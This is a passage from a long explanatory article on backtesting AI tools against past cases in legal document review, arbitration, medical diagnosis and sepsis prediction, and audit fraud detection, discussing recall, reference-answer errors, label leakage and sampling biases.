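It isn't clear who paid for the study. Relativity promotes it as independent in *Putting Gen AI to the Test*, and Keeling's summary appeared on Relativity's blog. The review company Cimplifi says in *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) that it hosted the data and supplied the reviewers, who didn't know they were in a study. None of these sources names a funder. Redgrave and Cimplifi both sell services built around such tools, and Relativity sells the tool. This doesn't make the numbers wrong,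 and Redgrave gave its data to two researchers who were likely to criticise it, which is more than most companies do.

The two researchers, Cormack and Grossman, argue that the headline compared different tasks. The team's 64% for active learning counted only documents that the software had suggested and a reviewer had then accepted. The 88% for aiR counted everything it selected, with no human check. When Cormack and Grossman applied the reviewers' decisions to both, aiR's recall was 59.5% and active learning's was 64%, a difference of three or four documents in the sample. Without those decisions, aiR's recall was 88% and active learning's was 97%.

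The first comparison is fair and useful. A firm that has people check aiR's selections before handing them over will lose some of the time saved, as well as responsive documents wherever those people disagree with the expert. aiR selected about 10,000 documents, and checking them at the reviewers' pace of roughly 30 an hour would take more than 300 hours.

The second comparison is less fair to aiR. The active learning tool reached its 97% by selecting 34,409 of the 45,004 documents before it stopped, about three-quarters of the collection, with a precision of about 9%. aiR selected less than a quarter. Cormack and Grossman acknowledge that using active learning this way would probably cost too much.

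Their stronger evidence against generative AI's superiority is that another program, S-CAL, roughly matched aiR after learning from the reviewers' decisions on 2,000 documents. Once the documents were in a suitable format, S-CAL took eight seconds to train and run on ordinary hardware. Cormack and Grossman invented S-CAL, so they have an interest in the result as well. S-CAL also agreed with the expert slightly more than the reviewers who had trained it did. Cormack and Grossman say this is consistent with their 2024 paper with three co-authors, *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*. One possible reason is that training on many decisions averages out some of the reviewers' random slips.

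Both sides rely on a single, unusually famous case. The opioid litigation drew years of press coverage, and Cormack and Grossman caution that results from such well-known documents may not carry over to obscure disputes. A firm would learn more by testing a tool on one of its own closed matters.

### One expert and 73 documents

All of these recall figures depend on one person's reading of 1,000 documents. Cameron, an analyst at the trade publication Legal IT Insider, made this a central criticism of the opioid study. In the 1,600-document study, two lawyers shared the work, but each document still had only one reader.

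After the blind review, Redgrave showed the expert 151 documents again, with aiR's reasoning. The expert had marked them as not responsive, but aiR had flagged them. He changed ten to responsive and another six to borderline. If the ten changes were right, he had originally missed at least 10 of 83 responsive documents, or 12%.

The first of several sources of uncertainty is chance. With only 73 responsive documents, each one moves recall by 1.4 percentage points, which is why aiR's interval runs from 78% to 94%. The whole collection could contain anywhere from about 2,600 to 4,100 responsive documents.

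The expert's own misses also affect recall. If the ten changes are correct, aiR's recall rises from 64 of 73 to 74 of 83, or 89%. The review team's recall would be between 57% and 69%, depending on how many of the ten it had found. These corrections could only raise aiR's recall, because the expert rechecked only documents that aiR had flagged. Nobody rechecked the roughly 770 documents that neither he nor aiR had marked as responsive. If 1% of those were responsive, aiR would have missed about eight more documents, and its recall would fall to 74 of 91, or 81%.

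Some of the ten changes may also have been wrong. Cameron points out that the expert may have been persuaded by fluent but mistaken reasoning, and that no second expert checked the changes. A better design would have given another expert the 151 documents mixed with a random selection of the others, without the tool's reasoning.

A different expert might have marked different documents as responsive. The contract reviewers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert accepted, and the expert rejected 61% of those that the reviewers accepted. If the reviewers' answers had been the reference, the expert's recall would have been 39%. Cormack and Grossman measure such agreement by overlap, which is the number of documents that both people mark as responsive divided by the number that at least one of them marks as responsive. The overlap here was 0.32, which looks low but is within the range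 of 0.16 to 0.35 that they cite for pairs of professional reviewers in earlier studies. Even one expert judging the same documents twice had an overlap of only 0.60 to 0.81.

Neither chance nor the ten changes can fully explain the gap between 88% and 64%. The expert's view of the rules could explain much more of it, since the lawyer who wrote aiR's prompt may have understood them similarly. A firm running its own backtest should use double coding and report the tool's recall against each reader.

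### Whether the other side may see the figures

A court ruled on access to this kind of information in the summer of 2026. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, subscribers accuse LinkedIn of monopolising a market. LinkedIn told them it would narrow its files with 25 search strings and then use aiR to identify which of the remaining documents were responsive, with people checking samples of each type of result. According to *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026), the subscribers asked for elusion estimates, the document error rate and the number of people checking the tool.

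Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused the request. An existing order required LinkedIn only to disclose that it was using TAR, and it had done so. The judge also treated the request as "discovery on discovery", an inquiry into how the other side searched its files, which courts allow only with evidence of a specific deficiency. The subscribers had pointed to the 204,444 documents in the target population, but the judge held that this number alone was not enough, as eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery* (2026) reports.

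Peck calls this the first federal ruling to accept generative AI for final decisions on responsiveness, but notes that the subscribers never challenged that use. Toal and colleagues more cautiously say that the court did not declare that it was approving AI.

The main argument for the ruling is consistency. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) describes generative AI as another predictive engine in a familiar process, which doesn't need its own rules. Lawyers rarely have to disclose the error rate of a human review team, and the studies above give no reason to assume people make fewer mistakes. If every use of AI led to a dispute over statistics, firms might also go back to slower methods.

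A party can hardly identify missing documents it has never seen, and an error rate is one of the few things that would help. Disclosing it also seems to require little extra work in this case. Paul Hastings' *When the AI Is the Reviewer* points out that the subscribers were in effect asking for the results of quality checks LinkedIn was already running. Forrest expects AI to make the burden of proof easier to meet, for example by finding emails that mention a report the other side never handed over.

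Lawyers who want the figures can negotiate for them at the start. WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026) recommends writing specific disclosure requirements into the agreement that governs electronic documents. ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) describes *James v. Cerebras Systems*, in which the two sides agreed to share their prompts, validation calculations and elusion rates. Such an agreement should also cover the number of documents selected and the precision of the selection, because recall can't be calculated from an elusion rate alone. In LinkedIn's case, these figures still wouldn't have covered any responsive documents that the 25 search strings had left out.

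The ruling concerns what a party must tell its opponent. It doesn't excuse a firm from measuring its tool, and Peck still regards recall, precision and elusion as important parts of a defensible review.

### Legal research and drafting

Document review has a fixed set of documents and a yes/no question about each, while a research memo or a draft contract has neither. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, distinguishes errors of commission, such as an invented citation, from errors of omission, such as a controlling precedent missing from the draft. A checker can look up every citation in a database, but finding a missing precedent requires doing the research again, because nothing in the text points to it.

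A firm can test a tool statistically by sampling tasks. It could take 200 research questions that its lawyers answered in the past, list the authorities that any competent answer had to include, and count how many of the tool's answers leave out at least one. Williams concludes that statistical methods like those used in document review don't apply, because a generated document is a particular piece of writing and not a sample from a population. That is true of one memo, but the 200 questions would be a sample of the firm's research tasks. Williams's proposals include shared error metrics and ways to test tools on private data, which would make such tests much easier.

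The list of authorities would need careful checking, like any other reference answer. The old memo may have missed a case that the tool finds, so someone has to check the tool's extra citations before counting them as errors. They also have to remove authorities that courts have since overruled, or instruct the tool to answer as of the original date. Errors also differ greatly in importance. Williams suggests measuring how often a failure occurs, how severe it is, and how likely someone is to catch it before it does harm. An invented case name is serious but easy to catch, while a precedent from the wrong jurisdiction may get past a busy reader.

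Good current figures are scarce. Williams cites studies in which general-purpose models gave wrong answers to 58–82% of questions about case law, and commercial research tools gave wrong or unsupported answers to 17–33%. Those studies tested models from 2023 and 2024, so the figures can't be used to estimate the error rates of today's tools. They also can't be compared with each other, because the studies used different methods. Williams notes that the New York State Bar Association tells lawyers in its guidance to vet tools for reliability, but has acknowledged the lack of independent studies and benchmarks.

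Summaries and chronologies can be only partly checked against known answers. Cameron notes that the opioid study tested only yes/no labels, although lawyers use the same kind of software to summarise evidence, and that a chronology has no answer key. A firm can still test part of a chronology by listing the 30 events that mattered most in a finished case and counting how many appear in the tool's version with the right date. An experienced lawyer would have to judge the emphasis and interpretation.

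### Past rulings as reference answers

Deciding a dispute seems easier to backtest, because every finished case has a decision. The American Arbitration Association, which administers private dispute resolution in the United States, built an AI arbitrator for construction disputes and tested it on past cases. It launched the system in November 2025 for disputes decided on documents alone, with a human arbitrator reviewing each award.

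The meaning of a match with a past award depends on what the tool is for. If a company wants to predict what a tribunal would decide, perhaps to work out whether to settle, the actual decision is the correct answer by definition. If the tool is going to decide disputes, its decisions need to be right, and a past award is only one qualified person's opinion. The award binds the parties, which a radiologist's reading of a scan does not, but it can still be wrong. Appeal courts overturn some judgments, but they rarely review the merits of arbitral awards, so the record usually doesn't show which awards were mistaken.

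If two experienced arbitrators, given the same old files, would name the same winner in 80% of them, and their errors are independent, then each has an error rate of about 11% by the double-coding formula given earlier. Even a perfect tool would therefore match only about 89% of past awards. A tool that matched 95% would be suspect, most likely because it had seen the outcomes or had learned to repeat the arbitrators' habitual mistakes.

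The organisation can measure this agreement directly by having several arbitrators decide a sample of old files without seeing the award. Where they disagree, it makes more sense to check whether the tool's result falls within their range. In construction disputes this applies to the sum awarded as well as the winner. If three arbitrators award $200,000, $240,000 and $310,000, a tool that awards $260,000 hasn't made an error just because the original award was $200,000.

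Tests also often go wrong in the choice of case file. Published judgments and awards are convenient because they usually begin with an account of the facts, but the judge or arbitrator wrote that account after hearing the case, and normally after deciding it. An arbitrator who has concluded that the builder caused the delay will describe the missed deliveries in detail and may pass over the owner's late design changes. If a tool names the winner from this summary, it has mainly shown that it can follow the arbitrator's emphasis. A proper test uses the claims, replies and evidence that the parties submitted. Published decisions may also be in the model's training data, so private awards are the better source if the parties' confidentiality terms allow their use.

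Past rulings also leave out most disputes. Parties tend to settle when the outcome is obvious to both, so the cases that reach a decision are often the closer ones. A tool's match rate on those cases is weak evidence of how it would handle the one-sided claims that people might bring if getting a decision became cheap and quick.

A tool could award the right sum while misreading the contract, and a backtest that compares only outcomes would count this as a success. The reasons matter too, because the losing party is entitled to know why it lost. Experts therefore need to read a sample of the tool's reasoning even where its result matches the award, preferably alongside human awards and without knowing which ones the tool wrote.

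## Running the test in medicine

Many hospital archives contain better reference answers than a law firm's, because a biopsy or the course of the illness has settled the diagnosis. But patients' records also show what doctors suspected at the time, and a tool can score well by repeating those suspicions.

### From old records to live patients

Medical researchers usually treat a backtest as the first part of a longer process:

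1. The developer tests the tool on its own records, using patients whose data it held back from training. This shows whether the tool has learned anything that applies beyond its training cases.
2. Another hospital tests it on its own past patients, which researchers call external validation. The patients, equipment and record-keeping are different, and the developer no longer chooses the reference answers.
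3. The hospital does a parallel run, known in medicine as a silent trial. This shows whether the tool copes with live data, including late and missing entries.
4. In a prospective clinical trial, clinicians see the output. This shows how they respond to it and, if the trial randomly assigns some patients to care without the tool, whether it improves their health.

*Prospective* means that researchers plan the data collection before the results exist, so a silent trial is prospective too. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* splits the last step into two parts, an early study of how clinicians use the tool and a randomised trial. It also adds monitoring after launch.

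*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a silent trial in Britain's National Health Service, in which radiologists could not see the tool's findings. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found only 75 published examples from 2015 to 2025 and no formal guidelines for running them. Nearly all of these trials reported statistics such as AUROC or precision, but far fewer checked the tool's outputs against what clinicians on site found to be true. Melissa McCradden, one of the review's researchers, hopes that silent trials will become mandatory, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

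### A tool that failed its silent trial

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports results for one tool on both old records and live patients. The tool uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney will need surgery for a blockage. The table gives results for the version that used images alone.

| Test | AUROC | Recall | False alarms among kidneys without a blockage |
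|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back part of the original records | 0.90 | 92% | 31% |
| First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 100% |
| First silent trial, after a change to the image files | 0.84 | 99% | 74% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 0.92 | 99% | 48% |

In the first silent trial, the tool flagged every kidney. The researchers suspected that the patients had changed, since the new ones were younger and more of their blockages were on the right side. Giving the tool each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The problem was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and converting the new images to JPEG restored most of the tool's accuracy. More testing on the original records would not have revealed this.

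The second silent trial is better evidence than the 0.84, because the researchers had used the first trial's cases to find the fault. Even in the second trial, judging from the figures, only about one flag in five was correct. The 75 images of blocked kidneys also came from just 28 children.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis throughout a hospital stay. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

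Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, where 0.5 is chance. In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and other researchers published a test of the model on nearly 40,000 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model raised an alert for almost one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients went on to have sepsis.

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to the reference answers. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, so the model learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise, and when. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but thought its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

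Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, then examined how much the model added to what doctors already knew. Using 77,582 stays at the same hospital, they calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time discarding more of the later scores.

| Scores included | AUROC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until the patient left | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
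| Only those before the patient met the formal definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before doctors ordered a test or treatment that suggests sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An invented example shows how a doctor's order can give the diagnosis away:

1. At 2:00 a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture and antibiotics.
2. The orders go into the patient's electronic record.
3. At 2:20 the model recalculates the patient's score. Antibiotics are one of its inputs, so the score rises and triggers an alert.
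4. At 2:50 new laboratory results mean that the patient meets the formal definition.
5. A backtest credits the model with a warning 30 minutes before sepsis began, although the doctor had acted 20 minutes before the alert.

In 85% of the stays with sepsis, doctors had ordered at least one such test or treatment before the patient met the definition. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition, a widely used standard. A model that warns an hour before the patient meets that definition could therefore be six hours behind a doctor.

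Doctors' orders probably explain only part of the drop from 0.62 to 0.47. Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs and patient history but no orders, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Any model has less data early in a stay. The scoring method may also have lowered both models' AUROCs, because it took each patient's highest score. Patients with sepsis typically met the definition within hours, while the others stayed for days and had more chances to get a high score.

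According to Becker's Hospital Review, Epic responded that several organisations had published evidence that the same model helped patients in other clinical settings. Results did vary widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the first version's AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in external tests.

Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that it is a different type of model, which each hospital trains on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic reported. When the researchers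 counted only scores from before clinicians acted, the range was still 0.80 to 0.90, so this version seems much less dependent on doctors' suspicions. The old version ran in the background on the same patients and scored 0.65 to 0.84.

The new version still produces many false alarms. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, precision was between 13% and 26%. That threshold varied from a score of 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital can't simply copy another's threshold.

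Even the 60% is a favorable estimate. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, and the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. If those cases count as missed, recall there falls from 60% to 42%.

By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the first. A published accuracy figure may therefore not describe the version a given hospital has.

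### Patients who are missing from the test

A backtest can also mislead because of which patients it includes. Spectrum bias occurs when the patients in a test are easier or harder to diagnose than those the tool will see in practice. Suppose a developer tests a pneumonia tool on people with advanced pneumonia and people with healthy lungs. It catches 95% of the first group and wrongly flags 5% of the second. A clinic then uses it on 1,000 patients with a cough:

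| Patients | Number | Share flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced pneumonia | 40 | 95% | 38 |
| Early pneumonia | 60 | 60% | 36 |
| Healthy lungs | 400 | 5% | 20 |
| Other lung disease | 500 | 20% | 100 |

The tool performs exactly as before on the two kinds of patient in the original test. But it now finds only 74 of the 100 pneumonia cases, and 120 of its 194 flags are wrong, a precision of 38%. If the clinic had adjusted the developer's figures for prevalence, using a recall of 95% and false alarms in 5% of the other patients, it would have expected a precision of 68%.

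Verification bias is the medical name for the selective labels problem described earlier, in which only some patients have a confirmed diagnosis. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 past patients had cancer. A new tool would flag 70 of them, along with 90 of the 900 without cancer. Doctors at the time biopsied 80% of the patients whom the tool would flag, because the same features worried them, but only 10% of the rest. If the backtest uses only patients with a biopsy, it gets these results:

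| | All 1,000 patients | Patients with a biopsy |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 70 of 100 | 56 of 59 |
| Recall | 70% | 95% |
| Patients without cancer correctly left unflagged | 810 of 900 | 81 of 153 |
| Specificity | 90% | 53% |
| Precision | 44% | 44% |

The tool looks far better at finding cancer than it is, and far worse at clearing healthy patients. Precision is still correct because it depends only on flagged patients, and in this example doctors biopsied the same share of flagged patients with cancer as of those without it. If the hospital knows the biopsy rates, the weighting described earlier corrects the other two figures. The correction is less reliable in real records, because doctors tend to biopsy the most worrying patients within both the flagged and unflagged groups.

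The sepsis research has the same problem. Wong and colleagues could count a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. A case that both the model and the doctors missed therefore did not count as a miss, and a case that the model caught but the doctors never treated counted as a false alarm. The model's alerts were also live during the study, so an alert could prompt the orders that then confirmed it. The researchers acknowledge this, but found no significant change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the new version launched.

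### Language models on published cases

Medical journals publish difficult cases with the final diagnosis, which makes the cases convenient for testing language models. The best-known series is in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, where specialists work through a real patient's illness. Earlier tests, including *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), gave the model a prepared description of the patient, so it did not have to decide what to ask or which tests to order.

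In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft researchers turned 304 of these cases into step-by-step encounters. Each began with two or three sentences about the patient. The tool could then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second language model, the "gatekeeper", had the full case file and released a finding only when the tool made a specific request.

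At first the gatekeeper returned "not available" when the published case didn't mention a test. This was a clue, because it showed that the patient's real doctors had not thought the test worth doing. The researchers changed the gatekeeper to generate a plausible result consistent with the rest of the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of its responses and found none that revealed the diagnosis.

A third model graded each final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as correct. A correct answer could therefore lack a detail, as long as the patient's treatment would stay much the same. Physicians also graded 112 of the answers and agreed with the model on all but five.

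Microsoft's system, which had OpenAI's o3 model play a panel of five doctors, was right in about 80% of cases, or 85.5% in its most expensive setting. The 21 physicians who took part averaged 20%. That figure is a poor estimate of how doctors perform at work, because the physicians could not use search engines, reference works or AI tools, or consult colleagues. They were also all generalists, who would normally refer many such patients to a specialist. The ban on searching was reasonable because the answers are online, but it meant the test compared a system trained on a vast medical literature with doctors working from memory.

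To check whether the models had memorised cases, Nori and colleagues set aside the 56 most recent ones, from 2024 and 2025, until they had finished designing the system. Most of these were published after the models' training cutoffs. The system did about as well on them as on the older cases, so memory is unlikely to explain most of its success. The check can't rule out a smaller effect, because a system that gets 80% of 56 cases right has a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 88%, and some of the 56 may still have been in the training data.

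Spectrum bias is a bigger obstacle to using these results. None of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the researchers could not measure how often the system would diagnose a serious disease in someone who didn't have one. That error rate would matter a great deal in an ordinary clinic, where most coughs are harmless.

### Language models with real patients

Tests in live care are still a small part of the research. *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support* cites a count of studies of medical language models published between January 2022 and September 2025. Of the 1,048 studies that used real-world clinical data, only 19 were prospective randomised trials.

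In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE, a Google system built on the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, in a Boston clinic. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients chatted by text with AMIE before an urgent care appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses. A physician watched every chat and never had to stop one for safety reasons. Eight weeks after the appointment, researchers took the final diagnosis from the patient's record.

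| | Microsoft's test | AMIE in the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 304 difficult published cases | 100 people with urgent care appointments |
| Information available to the tool | Answers to any specific question, and test results | The patient's typed answers |
| Correct if | The single final diagnosis was right | The diagnosis was on the tool's list |
| Tool's result | 80% to 85.5% | 90% (75% for the top three) |
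| Physicians' result | 20%, without their usual aids | Similar to AMIE in blinded ratings |

The two sets of scores are similar but measure different things. AMIE got credit for naming the right diagnosis anywhere on its list, and its patients mostly had the everyday complaints that Microsoft's test left out, but it could not examine anyone or order tests. The comparison with physicians changed most, as the wide gap in Microsoft's test disappeared when doctors worked in their own clinic and saw patients in person or on a call.

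Independent evaluators who didn't know which plans came from AMIE found no significant difference between AMIE and the doctors in the overall quality of their diagnoses or the safety of their treatment plans. They rated the doctors' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. In earlier tests with actors playing patients, AMIE had matched primary care doctors and done better in some respects. Tests with scripted actors don't show whether a plan suits a particular patient's circumstances or the clinic's resources.

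In the clinic study, doctors received AMIE's list of diagnoses before the appointment, so neither their own diagnoses nor the final ones in the records were made independently of AMIE. If the list influenced a doctor, the 90% is too high. With about 100 patients, the 95% interval for that figure runs from roughly 83% to 94%. The study excluded pregnant patients, mental health complaints, people whose main language was not English and anyone who needed emergency care. Every patient used AMIE, so the study can't show whether it improved anyone's health.

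Both studies used 2025 models, and newer ones may well score higher. But a hospital could not learn the false alarm rate for its own patients from a higher score on the journal cases. To measure that rate, it needs to backtest the model on a random sample of its ordinary patients and then run a silent trial.

### What researchers have to report

Two standards set out what a published test should disclose. TRIPOD+AI covers models that estimate the probability of a disease or a future event, such as the sepsis models. It has 27 main items, which Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) list in *TRIPOD+AI statement*. Researchers who test an existing model on past records should state, among other things:

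- where and when the data came from, and how well it represents the intended patients
- how they defined the outcome, and whether the people who judged it were blinded
- how and when someone measured each input, and what treatment the patients received
- how they chose the sample size and dealt with missing data
- how the test data differs from the data used to develop the model
- the model's performance with confidence intervals, including for important subgroups

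STARD-AI covers tests of diagnostic accuracy. Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, added 18 new or modified items to a 2015 standard. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* requires researchers to say whether the study was retrospective and whether they selected patients consecutively, at random or for convenience. They must also publish the full table of the tool's results against the reference answers.

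Several STARD-AI items help readers spot the biases described above. Researchers should report how severe the disease was in patients who had it, what other conditions the rest had, and whether this mix matches the patients the tool is for. They should explain how they handled patients with no reference answer, which can reveal verification bias. They should also say whether the people who decided the reference answers had access to the tool's output, and what treatment patients received between the tool's result and the final diagnosis.

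Both standards govern what researchers disclose, not how well they design the test. Collins and colleagues say that TRIPOD+AI is not a tool for judging a study's quality, so a study can follow every item and have used the wrong patients. A hospital can still ask a vendor to complete the relevant checklist before it agrees to a trial. An honest answer about inputs and timing would have shown that the first Epic sepsis model used antibiotic orders to predict a condition that doctors treat with antibiotics.

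## Running the test in audit

Auditors check whether a company's accounts contain material misstatements, meaning errors or frauds large enough to mislead people who rely on the accounts. Audit firms keep their working papers from past years and can test tools on them. However, those papers record only what the auditors found, and auditors often miss the worst frauds.

### Which audit tasks have known answers

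Reading contracts and invoices is the easiest audit task to backtest, because a second reader can usually check whether an invoice matches the amount in the ledger, or whether a contract lets the customer return the goods. Law firms' methods for testing document review apply here with little change.

Testing is harder when the tool also has to assess risk. *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), from the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), describes a hypothetical tool of this kind. A language model extracts terms such as bonuses and refunds from each sales contract and evaluates any terms that call for judgement. The tool then calculates a risk score, and auditors examine the contracts that score above a threshold. An audit firm can check the extraction against the text of old contracts. To check the scores, it would need to know which contracts the company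 had accounted for wrongly, but past auditors examined only a sample of the contracts.

Tools can also look for suspicious journal entries, the individual records in a company's ledger. Managers sometimes add false entries to inflate profits. Past audit files show which entries the auditors followed up and what they concluded. Most files contain no proven fraud, so a backtest on those files can measure how many false alarms a tool raises but not its recall, the share of fraudulent entries it catches.

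False alarms need careful reading because they can point to errors elsewhere. In an imaginary case in the FRC's *AI in audit* (2025), a tool flags some journals because their amounts are unusual for entries with the same description posted at that time. The auditors find that the amounts are correct, which suggests that the similar entries the tool did not flag may be riskier. They check those and find genuine transactions recorded under the wrong description. A simple backtest would count the flagged journals as false alarms and miss the wrongly described entries.

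For a company's accounts as a whole, the known answers come from restatements and enforcement actions. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) publishes many of its actions as Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Releases (AAERs), which describe the misconduct and typically order the company to correct its accounts. Researchers have long used AAERs to train and test models that predict fraud.

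### A fraud model tested on 2003 to 2008

In *Detecting Accounting Fraud in Publicly Traded U.S. Firms*, Bao, Ke and colleagues (2020) built a model to predict which companies' accounts would lead to an AAER. Its inputs were 28 raw figures from the annual accounts, such as inventories and receivables. They mainly compared it with an older statistical method, logistic regression, which used 14 financial ratios chosen by experts.

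The new model combined thousands of decision trees. Each tree learned from a sample that left out most of the honest companies, because a tree trained on all of them could do well by never predicting fraud. Later trees gave more weight to the cases earlier trees got wrong.

The full dataset covers 146,045 company-years from 1991 to 2014, according to Walker (2021), in *Critique of an Article on Machine Learning*. AAERs cover 964 of them, or 0.7%. The test for 2003 worked as follows:

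1. Train the model on accounts for 1991 to 2001.
2. Leave out 2002, because it takes time for frauds to come to light.
3. Score every company's accounts for 2003.
4. Flag the top 1%, about 60 companies, and count how many have an AAER covering that year.

The researchers repeated this for each year up to 2008, adding a year to the training data each time. Their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Introducing Machine Learning to Corporate Fraud Detection* (2020), reports an average AUC of 0.725 for the new model, compared with 0.672 for logistic regression and 0.5 for guessing.

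Bao and colleagues considered a second measure, NDCG@k, more useful to regulators, who can investigate only a few companies. NDCG@k counts only the frauds among the top k companies on the list. A fraud in position i adds 1/log₂(i + 1) to the total, so first place is worth 1 and 60th place about 0.17. Dividing the total by the highest possible total gives a score between 0 and 1. The new model scored 0.049 and logistic regression 0.028.

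In the top 1%, the new model found 16 fraudulent company-years and logistic regression found nine. Even if these counts are taken as given, they are weak evidence that the new model is better. If the two models found none of the same frauds, equally good models would produce a gap at least this wide about 23% of the time. The gap would be stronger evidence if they had found mostly the same frauds.

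### The same fraud in training and test

Many frauds last several years. If a model learns from a company's 2001 accounts that the company is fraudulent, it may recognise the company in 2003 without having learned anything about fraud. Bao and colleagues wrote that, to prevent this, they had relabelled a fraud's training years as honest whenever it spanned the training and test periods. Their program did this by matching the fraud's identifier in the two periods.

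Walker, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, reran the program and found that 17 of the 413 fraud cases had two identifiers. The researchers had split a case in two wherever there was a gap in the company's data. For example, the SEC's case against Delphi Corporation covered 2000 to 2004, but the dataset listed the earlier and later years as separate frauds. The program found no match between them, so it left Delphi's earlier years labelled as fraud in the training data, and the model then flagged Delphi in the test.

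Ten of the model's 16 correct flags came from these 17 cases. When Walker restored the SEC's original identifiers and ran the same program, correct flags fell from 16 to nine and precision fell from 4.5% to 2.5%, slightly below the 2.6% that the original article reported for logistic regression.

### What remained of the result

Bao, Ke and colleagues (2021) replied in *A Response to “Critique of an Article on Machine Learning”* that the issue did not alter their conclusions, and argued that Walker should have readjusted the number of trees after changing the training data. Walker (2021) pointed out in *Rejoinder to the Critique of an Article on Machine Learning* that the team's own readjusted model found only ten frauds.

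In 2022 the researchers published a correction. Klein (2023), in *Journal of Accounting Research's Report on Its Own Research-Misconduct Investigation*, quotes their admission that about 10% of the frauds spanning both periods had kept their fraud labels in training, "which in turn helped model performance". The corrected figures below come from Gow (2022), in *Should Bao et al. (2020) be retracted?*

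| | Logistic regression | New model as published | New model as corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.67 | 0.725 | 0.723 |
| NDCG@k | 0.027 | 0.049 | 0.024 |
| Frauds found in the top 1% | 8 (originally 9) | 16 | 10 |

The new model still ranks companies somewhat better overall, but it has lost its advantage at the top of the list, which its developers considered its most useful result. A score of ten against eight could easily be chance. *Using machine learning to detect misstatements* (2021) suggests that the results are weak partly because accounting figures alone are a poor way to detect misstatements and become more useful when combined with data about the audit and the share price.

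The correction put more emphasis on 2003 to 2005, when the new model still did better. Gow objects that the original article's main test period was 2003 to 2008. Readers can't tell whether a period chosen after the results are known is the fairest one or just the one that makes the model look best.

The researchers called the problem a coding error, while Walker and Gow say it lay in the data and looks like a deliberate choice. According to Klein, the journal closed its inquiry without establishing misconduct. Klein edits the journal that published Walker's critiques and considers the inquiry inadequate. Whatever the cause, an organisation can avoid the same mistake by keeping each company on one side of the split, or at least by checking for fraud cases on both sides.

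### Frauds that have not yet come to light

A company with no AAER counts as honest in this kind of test, even if nobody has ever investigated it. This is the selective labels problem again. If a tool flags a real but undiscovered fraud, the test counts it as a false alarm. Famous frauds can be missing too. Gow found no AAER directed at Enron itself, perhaps because the company went bankrupt soon after its fraud emerged.

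Delay makes recent years look cleaner than they are. An early draft of the study by Bao and colleagues put the average time between a fraud and its AAER at five years, according to Gow. Suppose that 60 companies commit fraud every year, and that a tool flags 100 companies a year, of which 40 are really fraudulent. The SEC eventually exposes every fraud, in an order unrelated to the tool's flags. Someone who tests the tool in 2026 might find this:

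| Year of accounts | Frauds exposed by 2026 | Flags that match an exposed fraud | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 54 | 36 | 36% |
| 2021 | 33 | 22 | 22% |
| 2024 | 12 | 8 | 8% |

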